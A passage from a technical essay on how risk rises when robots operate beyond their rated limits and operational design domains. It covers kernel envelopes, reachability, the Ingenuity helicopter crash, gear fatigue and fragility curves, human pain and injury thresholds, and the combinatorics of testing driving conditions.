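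The kernels were no more accurate than older statistical methods. On four two-dimensional shapes, they scored between 0.970 and 0.992 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while a Gaussian mixture, which fits a few overlapping bell curves, scored between 0.983 and 0.998. The kernels' advantages are that the same records always produce the same region, regardless of order, and that engineers can make the region exclude points known to lie outside it. The method did less well in a five-dimensional test, where a threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points outside the true region because the useful thresholds were very close to 1.

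For a realistic case, the researchers used two preliminary versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one that issues vertical advice and one horizontal. They built the ODDs from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states and tested each on a million others. Over 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid recorded conditions, it recognised only 59% of the test points inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The records didn't cover large parts of either ODD, and the method treats a condition with no nearby record as outside. An aircraft that relied on it would get many false alarms but would rarely be wrongly told it was inside its ODD, at least where the test conditions resemble real flight.

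The exclusion step worked well. The researchers removed a dangerous region from the vertical system's ODD. In this region, two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in height and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of held-out points from the region. The kernels accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when the researchers added the region's records as outside points.

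Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of the comparison. They argue that a learned detector would need its own training, safety assurance and even ODD, so it would move the problem instead of solving it. Some neural methods also give different results when the data arrive in a different order. These are good reasons for a regulator to prefer kernels, but they do not show that a neural detector would be less accurate.

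The paper acknowledges that its ODD reflects where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. An unsafe condition that appears in the records stays inside the ODD unless someone labels it unsafe. The paper also suggests using the fall in affinity to give graded warnings as a robot drifts away from known conditions. This works near the edge but poorly further out. At three kernel widths from a lone anchor the affinity is about 0.01, and at six widths it is about 0.00000002, so both look like zero. The logarithm of the affinity would work better for measuring large exceedances, because its magnitude keeps growing with distance.

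### Whether the robot can still get back

Two robots can exceed a limit by the same amount even though only one has time to recover. Engineers can use reachability analysis to tell them apart. They use the equations for how a robot moves, called its dynamics, to determine whether some sequence of commands would keep it out of harm even under the worst disturbance they allow for.

Two warehouse robots are driving towards the edge of a loading dock at 1 m/s, which exceeds the 0.5 m/s speed limit there by 100%. One is 0.5 m from the edge and the other is 0.2 m from it. The floor is wet, so their brakes slow them at 2 m/s². The stopping distance is v² ÷ 2b, where v is the speed and b is the braking rate, so each robot needs 0.25 m to stop. The first stops with 0.25 m to spare, and the second goes over the edge.

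In general, let h be the robot's distance from failure, here the distance to the edge. Engineers calculate

V(x) = max over commands, min over disturbances, min over time of h

V is the smallest gap the robot will ever have if its controller does as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. For the dock, V is d − v² ÷ (2b), where d is the present distance to the edge, v is the current speed and b is the wet-floor braking rate. The first robot has a V of 0.25 m. The second has a V of −0.05 m, which means it needs 5 cm more floor to stop than it has. The robot can still recover from the states where V is positive, and some of these may be well outside its rated limits.

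V is a better guide to an emergency than exceedance, but it depends on the engineers' choice of worst case. On a dry floor the second robot would stop with about 3 cm to spare, so a calculation that assumes a wet floor counts some robots as lost that would survive. A patch of oil that cut braking to 0.8 m/s² would send the first robot over too, despite its positive V. V also shows only that a bad outcome is possible, not how often it would happen.

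The amount of calculation is another obstacle. The standard exact method divides the range of each variable into small steps and works backwards from failure. The dock has two variables, distance and speed, so 100 steps of each give 10,000 combinations. An arm with six joints has 12 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so 100 steps of each would give 10²⁴ combinations. Engineers therefore simplify the model or settle for approximate bounds.

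### Conditions with no natural distance

Some limits are yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a car is on a closed road. Engineers can code this as 0 or 1, but a Euclidean sum would then treat driving on a closed road as equal to carrying twice the rated load, which has no physical basis. They can also write their own table of differences, in which a motorway is close to a dual carriageway and far from a footpath. The resulting distance reflects their judgement and should not be presented as a measurement.

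Asking why a category matters often reveals a quantity that can be measured, such as the depth of the water if flooding closed the road, or the distance to the nearest worker if roadworks closed it. Where no such quantity exists, a separate yes-or-no rule is better than an invented scale. The car then counts as outside its ODD on any closed road, whatever its speed, and the distance measure covers only the remaining attributes. The kernels of Christensen and colleagues do not remove this difficulty, because their definition assumes continuous parameters.

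The car also has to detect the closure. Every measure described so far depends on knowing the robot's condition, but a load sensor accurate to within 5% cannot reliably detect a 3% overload, and many driving conditions have no dedicated sensor.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could fill this gap without special training. They collected 2,320 photographs covering 232 conditions, such as road markings, signs, surface damage and weather. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the main condition in 73% of the photographs, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 72%, and Molmo-72B, the weakest of the four models, in 45%.

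The wording of the instructions mattered as much as the model. Given a plain list of all 232 conditions, GPT-4o found 40%. Splitting the task between five specialised prompts with step-by-step instructions raised this to 73%. Telling the model to check its own answers lowered the result to 36%, and making it identify the type of road first lowered it to 22%, probably because an early mistake caused later ones.

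Ünal and colleagues conclude that 73% is too low for a model to serve as a car's only ODD sensor. Real driving could well be harder, since they chose clear photographs taken mostly in daylight. The test did not count false alarms, which matter because an unnecessary emergency stop in dense traffic is dangerous. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even a model with a perfect score would only detect whether a condition was present, and measuring how far the car was outside its limits would take further work.

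### The loss of Ingenuity

Ingenuity was a helicopter weighing less than 2 kg that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built for up to five test flights on Mars over 30 days. It flew 72 times in almost three years. It crashed in January 2024 because of the terrain it was flying over, although its height and planned speed were well within what it had already achieved.

The Ingenuity helicopter navigated with a downward-facing camera. Software tracked pebbles and other features from one image to the next and calculated the helicopter's motion from theirs. The engineers designed this system for textured, flat ground. Assuming flat ground simplified the calculation, but NASA explained before Flight 9, in July 2021, that it could cause errors over uneven terrain. Features at different heights cross the image at different rates, and the software treated the difference as movement of the helicopter,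 which could send it in the wrong direction.

The lack of texture first caused concern in December 2021. The team had chosen the landing site for Flight 18 because it had no rocks to hit, but it turned out to have too few features to track. The site was safer for the landing gear but further outside the camera's limits. Cacan's *Flight 19* reports that the system issued warnings during the landing. The team planned to change the fault-protection settings for the next flight so that the same shortage of features would not trigger a premature landing during the climb. Flight 19 went ahead without damage.

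In October 2023, the team deliberately extended Ingenuity's flight envelope, reaching a height of 24 m on one flight and a speed of 10 m/s on another. By the end of the year, the helicopter was over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. According to SpaceNews, chief engineer Travis Brown described the navigation system as "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, though still within the experience of past flights. On Flight 71, the problem triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down at about 2.5 m/s sideways, five times the speed its designers had allowed for, which exceeded the limit by 400% and meant 25 times the sideways kinetic energy. It bounced and ploughed through the sand but showed no sign of damage.

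Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to check Ingenuity's systems and find out where it was. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that the helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered, took photographs and began to descend 19 seconds into the flight. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features. At 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact. The team restored communication the next day, and images that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

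In the most likely account, navigation errors again caused a fast sideways touchdown, this time on the slope of a ripple. The impact made the helicopter pitch and roll, which bent the spinning blades beyond their design limits. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. Violent shaking from the unbalanced rotor then tore off the rest of one blade, and the demand for power cut off communication.

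Some of this is uncertain because the investigators had limited data and photographs. They first suspected that the blades had struck the ground, but later rejected that explanation. At a briefing covered by SpaceNews, Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 might have broken the blades just before touchdown. If so, the helicopter's limits had narrowed between the two flights, and Flight 72 started with less margin than anyone knew.

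Limits on height and speed would have given no warning before take-off, because Flight 72 reached half the record height and its plan included no horizontal travel. The helicopter did exceed its limit on sideways speed at landing, but only at impact. The relevant dimension was the number of features the camera could track, and the warnings on Flight 18 show that the helicopter could detect a shortage of them.

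A kernel envelope that included this number and was built from only the first five flights would probably have placed the sand ripples well outside it. But if the team had added each successful flight to the records, as seems natural, the safe landing on Flight 18 would have extended the envelope to include bland sand. Brown's remark that Flight 70 was still within past experience describes the same effect. Reachability adds information that the count of features omits, because a helicopter above featureless ground has to land somewhere, and over a wide field of ripples every landing site within range may be as bad as the one below.

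JPL has since worked on the navigation itself. NASA reported in December 2025 that its engineers had flown three research drones over the dunes of Death Valley and the Mojave Desert. They chose the dunes for the same lack of features, and learned from the flights how different camera filters help a drone track the ground.

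## Measuring by test how risk rises past the boundary

Knowing how far a robot is past a limit helps only if engineers also know how dangerous that distance is. For a single part, they can measure this by overloading samples on a test bench, recording which ones fail, and plotting the probability of failure against load. The plot, called a fragility curve, is a slice through the risk surface along one dimension, with speed, reach and temperature held fixed.

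### Breaking samples on purpose

The most direct test runs a part at a constant load until it fails, which can take years. Harmonic Drive's catalogue *Cup Type Component Sets & Housed Units* covers the CSG-25, the strain-wave gear whose torque limits appeared earlier. At the rated torque and 2,000 motor revolutions a minute, 90% of gears in its series should last 10,000 hours and half should last 50,000. Running continuously, a test would take 14 months to reach the lower figure and almost six years to reach the higher one. Engineers can shorten the test by raising the load and using the result to calculate the part's life in normal use, but this works only if the higher load doesn't change how the part fails.

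The samples also have to resemble the parts in service. Du, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Research on the Axial Assembly Stress and Fatigue Life*, ran life tests on robot gears with different assembly errors, because a gear slightly out of place along its axis has a different stress pattern. A curve from well-assembled gears may be too optimistic for gears with assembly errors.

Records from working robots are a poor substitute for tests. Guida, Bertolino and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Major Fault-to-Failure Mechanisms in Harmonic Drives*, note that industrial robots often run for tens of thousands of hours between failures, so the records contain few faults. Mechanical wear can also go unnoticed because the control software compensates for it by sending more current to the motor.

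A step test is quicker. The engineer starts with a light load and raises it in steps until the sample fails, so every sample gives an estimate of its own strength. If a joint holds 14 kg and breaks at 15 kg, its strength is between the two. The method works only if the earlier loads did not weaken the sample. If holding 14 kg cracked the joint, the test will underestimate what a fresh joint could carry.

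Testing each sample once, at a single load, avoids that problem but provides less information, since each result is only a pass or a fail. To get a curve from these results, the engineer picks a formula with an adjustable median and spread. For any choice of these, the formula gives each sample a probability of failing, p. The engineer multiplies p for every failed sample by 1 − p for every surviving one, and chooses the median and spread that make the product largest.

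Measuring small probabilities this way takes many tests. If one of ten tested joints fails at some load, the true probability of failure could be from 0.3% to 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the probability is below 0.5% would take 598 joints tested without a failure. Most engineers therefore test at loads where failures are common and extrapolate down to the loads they care about.

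### Wear, fatigue and heat

Wear has no sharp limit, so an overloaded gear keeps working but has a shorter life. For the bearing inside a strain-wave gear, life falls with the cube of the average torque, so 1.5 times the rated torque leaves 30% of the life and twice the rated torque leaves 12.5%. For the CSG-25, twice the rated torque is 174 Nm, which is above the maker's 140 Nm limit for average torque, so the 12.5% figure extends the formula past the range the maker allows.

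A lifetime becomes a risk once someone fixes a period of use. If the gears' lives follow a Weibull distribution, a common choice for bearings, the two catalogue figures determine the whole curve:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−0.693 × (t ÷ L₅₀)^1.17)

Here F is the probability of failure by time t and L₅₀ is the median life at the load in question. For a job of 5,000 hours at the rated motor speed, the results are:

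| Average torque | Median life | Probability of failure within 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rated | 50,000 hours | 5% |
| 1.5 × rated | 14,800 hours | 18% |
| 2 × rated | 6,250 hours | 41% |

The same formula gives a hazard rate, the probability of failure per hour for a gear that has not yet failed. Doubling the torque multiplies the hazard rate by about 11 at any age.

Gear teeth wear out through fatigue, as repeated stress opens pits in their surfaces. Guida and colleagues use the standard relationship

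σᵐ × N = C

where σ is the stress, N is the number of cycles to failure, and m and C are constants that come from tests on the material. In their formula for tooth contact, the stress grows with the square root of the load. If m is 6, doubling the load therefore leaves 12.5% of the life, as for the bearing. If m is 10, it leaves 3%. An engineer who gets the exponent slightly wrong can get the life at a heavy overload very wrong.

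Real joints carry a mixture of loads. Miner's sum adds up the damage by assuming that each hour uses a fixed share of the part's life:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n is the time spent at each load and N is the time the part would last at that load alone. The part should fail when D reaches 1. Suppose a CSG-25 has spent 20,000 hours at its rated torque, 5,000 hours at 1.5 times that and 1,000 hours at twice the rated torque. D is then 0.40 + 0.34 + 0.16 = 0.90, so the part has about 5,100 hours left at the rated torque, or 640 at twice that. The maker's rule for averaging torque over a working cycle, which cubes each torque first, is another form of Miner's sum.

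Miner's sum ignores the order of the loads, which often affects how long a part lasts. A heavy load early on may start a crack that ordinary loads then lengthen, whereas a crack started by the same load near the end of the part's life would have little time to grow. Parts can therefore fail when the sum is well below 1 or survive when it is well above 1.

Motors have a limit that depends on time in a different way. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current. A load 50% over the rating therefore produces 2.25 times the heat. If the rated load would eventually warm the motor exactly to its permitted temperature, a motor that starts cold and carries k times that load reaches the limit after

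t = −τ × ln(1 − 1/k²)

where τ is the time constant, a measure of how slowly the motor warms up. With a time constant of 20 minutes, the motor has 24 minutes at 1.2 times the rated load, 12 minutes at 1.5 times and under 6 minutes at twice. Unlike wear, the heat drains away when the motor rests. An overload of two minutes may cost nothing, which makes the motor a closer match than the gear for Gupta and colleagues' example of a car at the redline.

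### S-curves

When a part either holds or breaks at once, the fragility curve usually has the shape of an S. Few parts fail at low loads, most fail around the median strength, and nearly all have failed well above it. Suppose an arm's joints have a median strength of twice the rating, and the logarithm of their strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. The probability of failure at x times the rating is

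P(x) = Φ(ln(x ÷ 2) ÷ 0.2)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Many researchers use a log-logistic curve instead, which has a similar shape but thicker tails. With the same median and standard deviation, the two compare as follows:

| Load ÷ rating | Log-normal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.03% | 0.19% |
| 1.2 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 87% | 88% |

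The two curves are so close at 1.5 times the rating and above that an engineer would have to break hundreds of joints to tell them apart. But at the rating, one gives seven times the risk of the other, so an estimate of the risk there extrapolated from heavy overloads depends more on the choice of formula than on the data.

### Pain and injury

The most thorough S-curves in robotics come from tests on people. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, requires that accidental contact cause no more than the onset of pain. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) measured that onset in 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. For impacts, they swung a weighted pendulum at each place, raising its speed in steps of 0.05 m/s (0.01 m/s for the head) until the volunteer reported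 slight pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before the impact.

For a blunt impact on the back of the hand, the fitted curve is

P(F) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ln F − 5.25) ÷ 0.26))

where F is the peak force in newtons. About 8% of people would feel pain at 100 N, 29% at 150 N, 55% at 200 N and 74% at 250 N. Behrens and colleagues propose 250 N as the limit, because the existing ISO limits for pinching also use the 75th percentile. Three people in four would therefore already feel some pain at the limit. This is less alarming than it sounds, since none of the volunteers suffered even a slight injury, and earlier studies suggest that bruising starts at roughly three times the force that causes pain. But it does mean that the limit is well up the curve for pain, while it is probably still near the foot of the curve for injury.

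Such curves do not transfer easily from one laboratory to another. Behrens and colleagues tested 11 people with the same type of aluminium block that Melia and colleagues had pressed against people in an earlier study. Melia's 90th-percentile pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as Behrens's, and for the abdomen they were 335 N/cm² compared with 49. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which describes impact tests on 37 people, also reports large differences between studies and attributes them to different contact conditions. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, people began to feel pain below the ISO limits and reached the most they would bear above them.

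ISO's approach assumes that a limit based on pain also prevents injury. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries* by subjecting 22 people to increasing impacts over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. For four places on the hand and arm, they compared the pain limits with the level at which a quarter of people would be injured. The pain limits gave suitable protection at only some of these places.

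Nobody can ethically run such a test with sharp objects. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, used pigs' feet in place of hands. One pendulum carried the foot and could swing away freely, as a person's arm would. A second one, with an effective mass of 3 to 9 kg to represent the robot, struck it at speeds of up to 2 m/s. Of 714 valid impacts, 333 cut the skin and 19 damaged bone or tendon. With 6.4 kg behind the foot, the proportions of impacts that cut the skin were:

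| Shape that struck the foot | Up to 0.5 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 0% | 8% | 32% |
| Pointed corner | 17% | 32% | 63% |
| Sheet 1.5 mm thick | 0% | 6% | 40% |

Each column pools all the speeds up to the one shown, so the risk at exactly 2 m/s is presumably higher than the figure in the last column. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that injuries are unlikely below 0.5 m/s, which fits the results for the wedge and the sheet better than those for the corner, where one impact in six cut the skin. In the slow tests, impacts meant to be at 0.25 m/s averaged 0.34 m/s. All these figures are for a hand free to recoil. The masses and speeds that caused injury were more than twice as high as in the team's earlier tests on clamped feet.

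Injury risk also depends on the direction of impact. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) reports 1,080 impacts on pig tissue, in which glancing blows needed more energy to injure than perpendicular ones. A robot's speed and mass alone are therefore not enough to place it exactly on an injury curve.

Mass has a smaller effect than one might expect. When a robot hits a hand that can move, the energy available to deform the tissue is ½mv², where m is the reduced mass:

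m = (robot mass × hand mass) ÷ (robot mass + hand mass)

For a 0.6 kg hand, a 3 kg robot gives a reduced mass of 0.50 kg and a 90 kg robot gives 0.60 kg. Making the robot 30 times as heavy therefore adds only 19% to the energy, whereas doubling its speed quadruples the energy. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, also concludes that once the robot is much heavier than the body part, the safe speed depends mainly on the person. The risk surface therefore rises and then flattens along the mass axis, unless a wall or table traps the hand.

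### Cliffs

Some failures happen at a threshold, with little warning below it. A wheeled robot standing on a slope tips over sideways when its centre of mass passes beyond its lower wheels:

tan(tipping angle) = half the wheelbase width ÷ height of the centre of mass

If the half-width is 0.2 m and the centre of mass is 0.5 m above the ground, the robot tips at 21.8 degrees. A tall load that raises the centre of mass to 0.6 m lowers this angle to 18.4 degrees. The unloaded robot is stable at 21 degrees and falls at 22, so a plot of risk against slope is a step from 0 to 1.

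In practice nobody knows the slope angle exactly. If the robot's slope sensor has a standard error of 1 degree, the probability of tipping is 16% at a reading of 20.8 degrees and 84% at 22.8. The probability now rises along a narrow S-curve instead of jumping from 0 to 100% at the tipping angle. The curve's width comes from uncertainty about the slope angle, not from any property of the robot. A better sensor would make the curve steeper and let the robot work closer to its tipping angle.

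Strain-wave gears have a similar threshold. Under too much torque, a turning gear's flexible teeth jump out of the rigid ring and land in the wrong place, which engineers call ratcheting. Harmonic Drive gives the torque at which this happens in a CSG gear of size 25. The distance between the largest permitted torque and the cliff varies a good deal with the gear ratio:

| Gear ratio | Largest permitted momentary torque | Torque at which teeth skip | Skipping torque ÷ permitted torque |
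|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 242 Nm | 580 Nm | 2.4 |
| 80 | 332 Nm | 880 Nm | 2.7 |
| 100 | 369 Nm | 650 Nm | 1.8 |
| 160 | 408 Nm | 580 Nm | 1.4 |

A robot 50% over its permitted torque would therefore be past the torque at which risk rises sharply with one of these gears, and well below it with the others. The outer ring's bolts have a limit of 419 Nm and might slip first. If the gear is stationary when overloaded, the cup tends to buckle instead, at 1,700 Nm in this size.

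Skipping also wears the gear's teeth, and Harmonic Drive warns that the gear may then skip at a lower torque. An arm that has survived one collision may therefore fail in a milder one. For the same reason, a step test can measure each gear's original skipping torque only once.

A wheel on soft ground loses grip in a way that is gradual at first. Engineers measure it by the slip ratio:

s = (commanded speed − actual speed) ÷ commanded speed

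A rover takes twice as long as planned to cover the ground at a slip of 0.5 and ten times as long at 0.9, and at a slip of 1 its wheels turn without moving it. *A Physics-Based Continuum Model for Versatile, Scalable, and Fast Terramechanics Simulation* (Unjhawala, Bakke and colleagues, 2025) checked a simulator against tests with NASA's MGRU3 rover on a soil ramp at angles from 0 to 30 degrees. The wheels turned at a constant 0.8 radians a second, so the loss of forward speed at each angle gave a curve of slip against slope.

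Simulation can make such curves easier to produce. *Using physics-based simulation towards eliminating empiricism in extraterrestrial terramechanics applications* (2024) found that a single 22 kg wheel gave a good indication of how the full 88 kg rover would perform, and that the curve hardly changed with wheel speed up to a critical value. A laboratory could therefore learn a lot from one wheel in a box of soil, though a curve for one soil does not apply to another.

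The final loss of grip can be quick. *Terrain-Adaptive Grouser Wheel for Optimal Planetary Exploration* (2026) describes a wheel with adjustable grousers, the ridges that dig into the ground. With 24 mm grousers in loose sand, slip was lower at first but then climbed, and after about 2.4 seconds the wheel was spinning in place. The grouser height and the sand stayed the same throughout, so a risk curve plotted against either would not show the loss of grip. A robot that measured its own slip would have had about two seconds to react.

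### Pushing legged robots until they fall

Legged robots suit this kind of test because researchers can easily simulate thousands of falls. *RecoverFormer* (2026) tested a controller on a simulated Unitree G1, a 35 kg humanoid, by pushing its torso for a tenth of a second from eight directions, with 200 trials at each force. The robot recovered every time at up to 100 N and in more than 68% of trials at 250 to 300 N. With 200 trials, the 68% is accurate to within about 6 percentage points. Even at the highest force, fewer than half the pushes caused a fall, so the test gives only the lower part of an S-curve.

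Tests at moderate forces may not show which controller will perform best at larger ones. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several controllers trained with pushes of up to 150 N. The one with the best recovery rate in that range was not the best above it, when pushes reached 300 N.

For legged robots too, risk depends on the direction of the push. *LocoWM* (2026) measured how often a walking robot kept its payload when pushed, and plotted the force in each direction that made it lose the payload half the time. These forces form a contour line on a two-dimensional risk surface, and they are larger for sideways pushes than for forward or backward ones. The small two-legged robot in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) showed a different pattern. In more than 300 pushes, it withstood those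 from behind and from the sides best, and was generally weaker against those from the front.

In the tests on the two-legged robot, the researchers recorded the largest push it survived in each direction. This maximum is easier to measure than a risk curve but harder to interpret, because it can come from a lucky recovery, which becomes more likely as the number of pushes increases. One sector's result differed noticeably from those of neighbouring sectors, which the researchers attributed to too little data.

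Tests on physical robots are often less exact. *ReLoco* (2026) reports that a humanoid kept going, or got up and carried on, in all 20 usable trials in which someone kicked it. The researchers did not measure the force of the kicks, and they acknowledge that the trials do not establish the largest force the robot can survive. *Hold Before You Step* (2026) is more exact because it measures the force of its pushes with a load cell, a type of force sensor. Such tests need an upper limit for safety or convenience, and this one capped the score at 80 N. A robot that scores 80 N has a strength of at least 80 N, so fitting a curve as if the score were its exact strength will make the robot look weaker than it is.

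### Scores that nobody measured

Many published risk functions for robots do not come from tests at all. Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, wrote formulas for how dangerous an arm is to a nearby person. Their distance score is

r = exp(−α × (d − d_min))

where d is the distance to the person, d_min is the minimum safe distance and α sets how quickly the score falls. A speed score grows with the square of the arm's speed above 0.25 m/s and also takes its direction into account. A third score rises as the person's head turns away from the arm. The total is a weighted average in which the head counts double.

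The formulas are transparent, quick to calculate and need no accident data. However, the designers chose the exponential, the square and the weights because they seemed reasonable, not by measuring risk. If an arm moves at full speed towards someone who is at the minimum safe distance and watching it, the total is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.50. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s towards someone who is near the limit of its reach and facing away, the total is at least (0 + 0.25 + 2) ÷ 4 = 0.56. The formula therefore ranks the slow, distant arm as the greater hazard, although no injury data support that ranking.

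Katranis and colleagues tried the scores on recordings of a UR10 arm handing objects to a person, staged in a safe and a dangerous version. The speed scores were nearly identical in both, but the distance score stayed high for longer in the dangerous version. The test shows that the score can separate two scenes that people had already labelled, but it doesn't establish what chance of injury a total of, say, 0.6 represents. The paper also has a condition reversed, so that, as printed, the total is zero whenever the person is within the arm's reach.

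An engineer could replace parts of such a score with measurements. The pig-foot tests, for example, could supply the speed term for a robot that handles sharp-edged parts. The probability that a person who looks away will be hit is much harder to measure, which may be why designers guess it.

### Does the surface always steepen?

The log-normal curve for the arm's joints steepens at first and then flattens, which contradicts Gupta and colleagues' claim that the risk surface always steepens with distance from the factor-of-safety boundary. Adding a tenth of the rating to the load raises the probability of failure by about 1 percentage point at 1.2 times the rating, 6 points at 1.5 times and 10 points at 1.9 times, but only 4 points at 2.5 times. Any curve that approaches 1 has to flatten, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

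The claim therefore depends on where engineers put the boundary. If they put it at 1.5 times the rating, where 7.5% of joints fail, the curve steepens for a while beyond it and then flattens. If they put it at the typical strength, as with the 10 kg arm that fails at 15 kg, the curve is already past its steepest point and keeps flattening. The pain curve for the back of the hand also flattens past its steepest point, which is near 166 N. Going from 150 to 200 N adds 26 percentage points, but going from the proposed limit of 250 N to 300 N adds only 11.

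The claim could still hold if risk were measured differently. A hazard rate has no upper limit, and for the gear bearing it grows with roughly the 3.5th power of the torque, so it keeps steepening as torque rises. Weighting by severity can have a similar effect. Once a collision is almost certain, its probability can hardly rise further, but the energy of the impact still grows with the square of the speed. Neither measure helps with sudden jumps in risk. The tipping risk is flat up to 21.8 degrees, jumps, and is flat again, so its slope at 15 degrees can't be used to predict the risk at 22 degrees.

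Going further past a limit sometimes reduces the risk. For example, an 18 kg load at a reach of 1 m overloads the gear in a CSG-25 joint at an acceleration of 2 m/s². By the maker's formula, the load's resonance frequency is about 6.6 Hz. The gear flexes twice per motor turn, so the motor excites this vibration at about 200 revolutions a minute, when the joint is turning at 12 degrees a second. Harmonic Drive advises passing through the resonance speed quickly, and Guida and colleagues warn that staying there wears the flexible cup and makes cracks more likely. In terms of vibration, the overloaded joint is therefore safer at 20 degrees a second than at 12.

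Lower slip isn't always safer either. *Deep Probabilistic Traversability with Test-time Adaptation for Uncertainty-aware Planetary Rover Navigation* (2024) also defines negative slip, in which a rover moves faster than its wheels command, as it might when sliding downhill. The rover gets stuck when slip is near +1 and goes out of control when it is near −1, so the safest value is somewhere between. A monitor built on the assumption that less is always safer could slow the overloaded joint from 20 degrees a second to 12, the worst speed available, and hold it there.

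## Why driving has too many conditions to test one by one

A fragility curve covers only one attribute. To map a whole risk surface this way, engineers would have to test the attributes in combination, and each added attribute multiplies the number of tests. Ten settings for each of six attributes make a million combinations, which an automatic bench running one test a minute could finish in about two years. Twenty attributes make 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer simulating a billion of them a second would need about 3,200 years.

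Driving has at least 20 dimensions, which ISO 34503, the standard for specifying ODDs, sorts into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers special zones such as school zones, junctions, permanent structures such as tunnels, temporary ones such as roadworks, and six attributes of the road itself (type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface). Environmental conditions include wind, rain, snow, airborne particles such as smoke, lighting and data connections. Dynamic elements include traffic density, the kinds of road user present, emergency vehicles and the car's own speed. Several of these dimensions divide further. Geometry, for example, includes bends, gradients and camber. Ünal and colleagues needed 232 separate conditions for their photographs.

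Many combinations cannot occur, such as a motorway through a school zone, but excluding them still leaves too many to test one by one. If only one combination in a million is possible, 10¹⁴ remain.

### Space in 20 dimensions

Suppose engineers rescale each attribute to run from 0 at its lower limit to 1 at its upper limit, so that the permitted conditions form a cube. The share of the cube that lies within 5% of some face is

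share = 1 − 0.9ᵈ

where d is the number of dimensions. The share is 19% in 2 dimensions, 47% in 6 and 88% in 20. A condition picked at random from a 20-dimensional ODD is therefore nearly always close to some limit, and an alarm that sounded within 5% of any limit would seldom be silent. Even if only the upper limit of each attribute matters, the share is 64%.

A fixed number of tests also covers each attribute more thinly as attributes are added. About a million tests can cover every combination of ten settings each for 6 attributes, but only two settings each for 20. With two settings, engineers could test dry weather and a downpour, or noon and midnight, but nothing in between.

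Distance also becomes less informative as the number of dimensions grows. The distance between two random points in a square has a standard deviation of about 48% of its average. In a 20-dimensional cube the figure is 13%, so the nearest tested condition is not much nearer than the rest. This weakens any method that relies on a new condition's distance from past records, including the kernels of Christensen and colleagues. Correlation reduces the problem, because rain, wet asphalt and poor visibility tend to occur together, and real driving may vary along far fewer than 20 independent dimensions. But engineers often most want to know about the unusual combinations that break the correlation.

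### One hard test in place of many easy ones

If risk never falls when an attribute gets worse, passing one hard test makes every milder test unnecessary, as with the arm tested at 15 kg. A car that stops in time at 60 km/h in heavy rain with 80 m of visibility should also stop in time at 50 km/h in light rain with 100 m of visibility.

A single pass clears less of the range as the number of dimensions grows. A pass at 80% of the way up each axis clears 64% of the range in 2 dimensions, but only 1.2% in 20. To clear the whole range, engineers would have to test every attribute at its worst setting at once, which might mean driving at top speed through a crowded junction at night, on ice and in fog. The car would fail, and they would learn nothing about milder conditions.

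Many driving attributes also have no natural order. A roundabout is neither a milder nor a harsher version of a crossroads, so passing a test at one does not show that the vehicle would pass at the other. Even when an attribute has an order, risk may not follow it, as with the overloaded gear that vibrates less at a higher speed.

### Testing pairs and triples

Engineers often start with good conditions and worsen one attribute at a time. With 20 attributes and ten settings of each, this takes only 181 tests, but it can't reveal a failure that occurs only when two attributes change together. For example, a car might cope with rain by day and with dry roads at night, but fail to detect lane markings at night when headlights reflect off wet asphalt.

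Combinatorial testing catches such failures by making sure that every pair of settings appears in at least one test. A single test sets all 20 attributes, so it covers 190 pairs. Covering all 19,000 pairs takes at least 100 tests, and practical methods need about 200. Covering every triple takes at least 1,000 tests, and in practice a few thousand. Both are far fewer than the 10²⁰ tests needed to cover every full combination. The method suits ordinary software well because most known bugs depend on only one or two settings.

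This method needs fewer tests because it ignores larger combinations. Any four attributes have 10,000 combinations of settings, and 200 tests can include at most 2% of them. The tests would probably miss a failure that occurs only with four particular settings.

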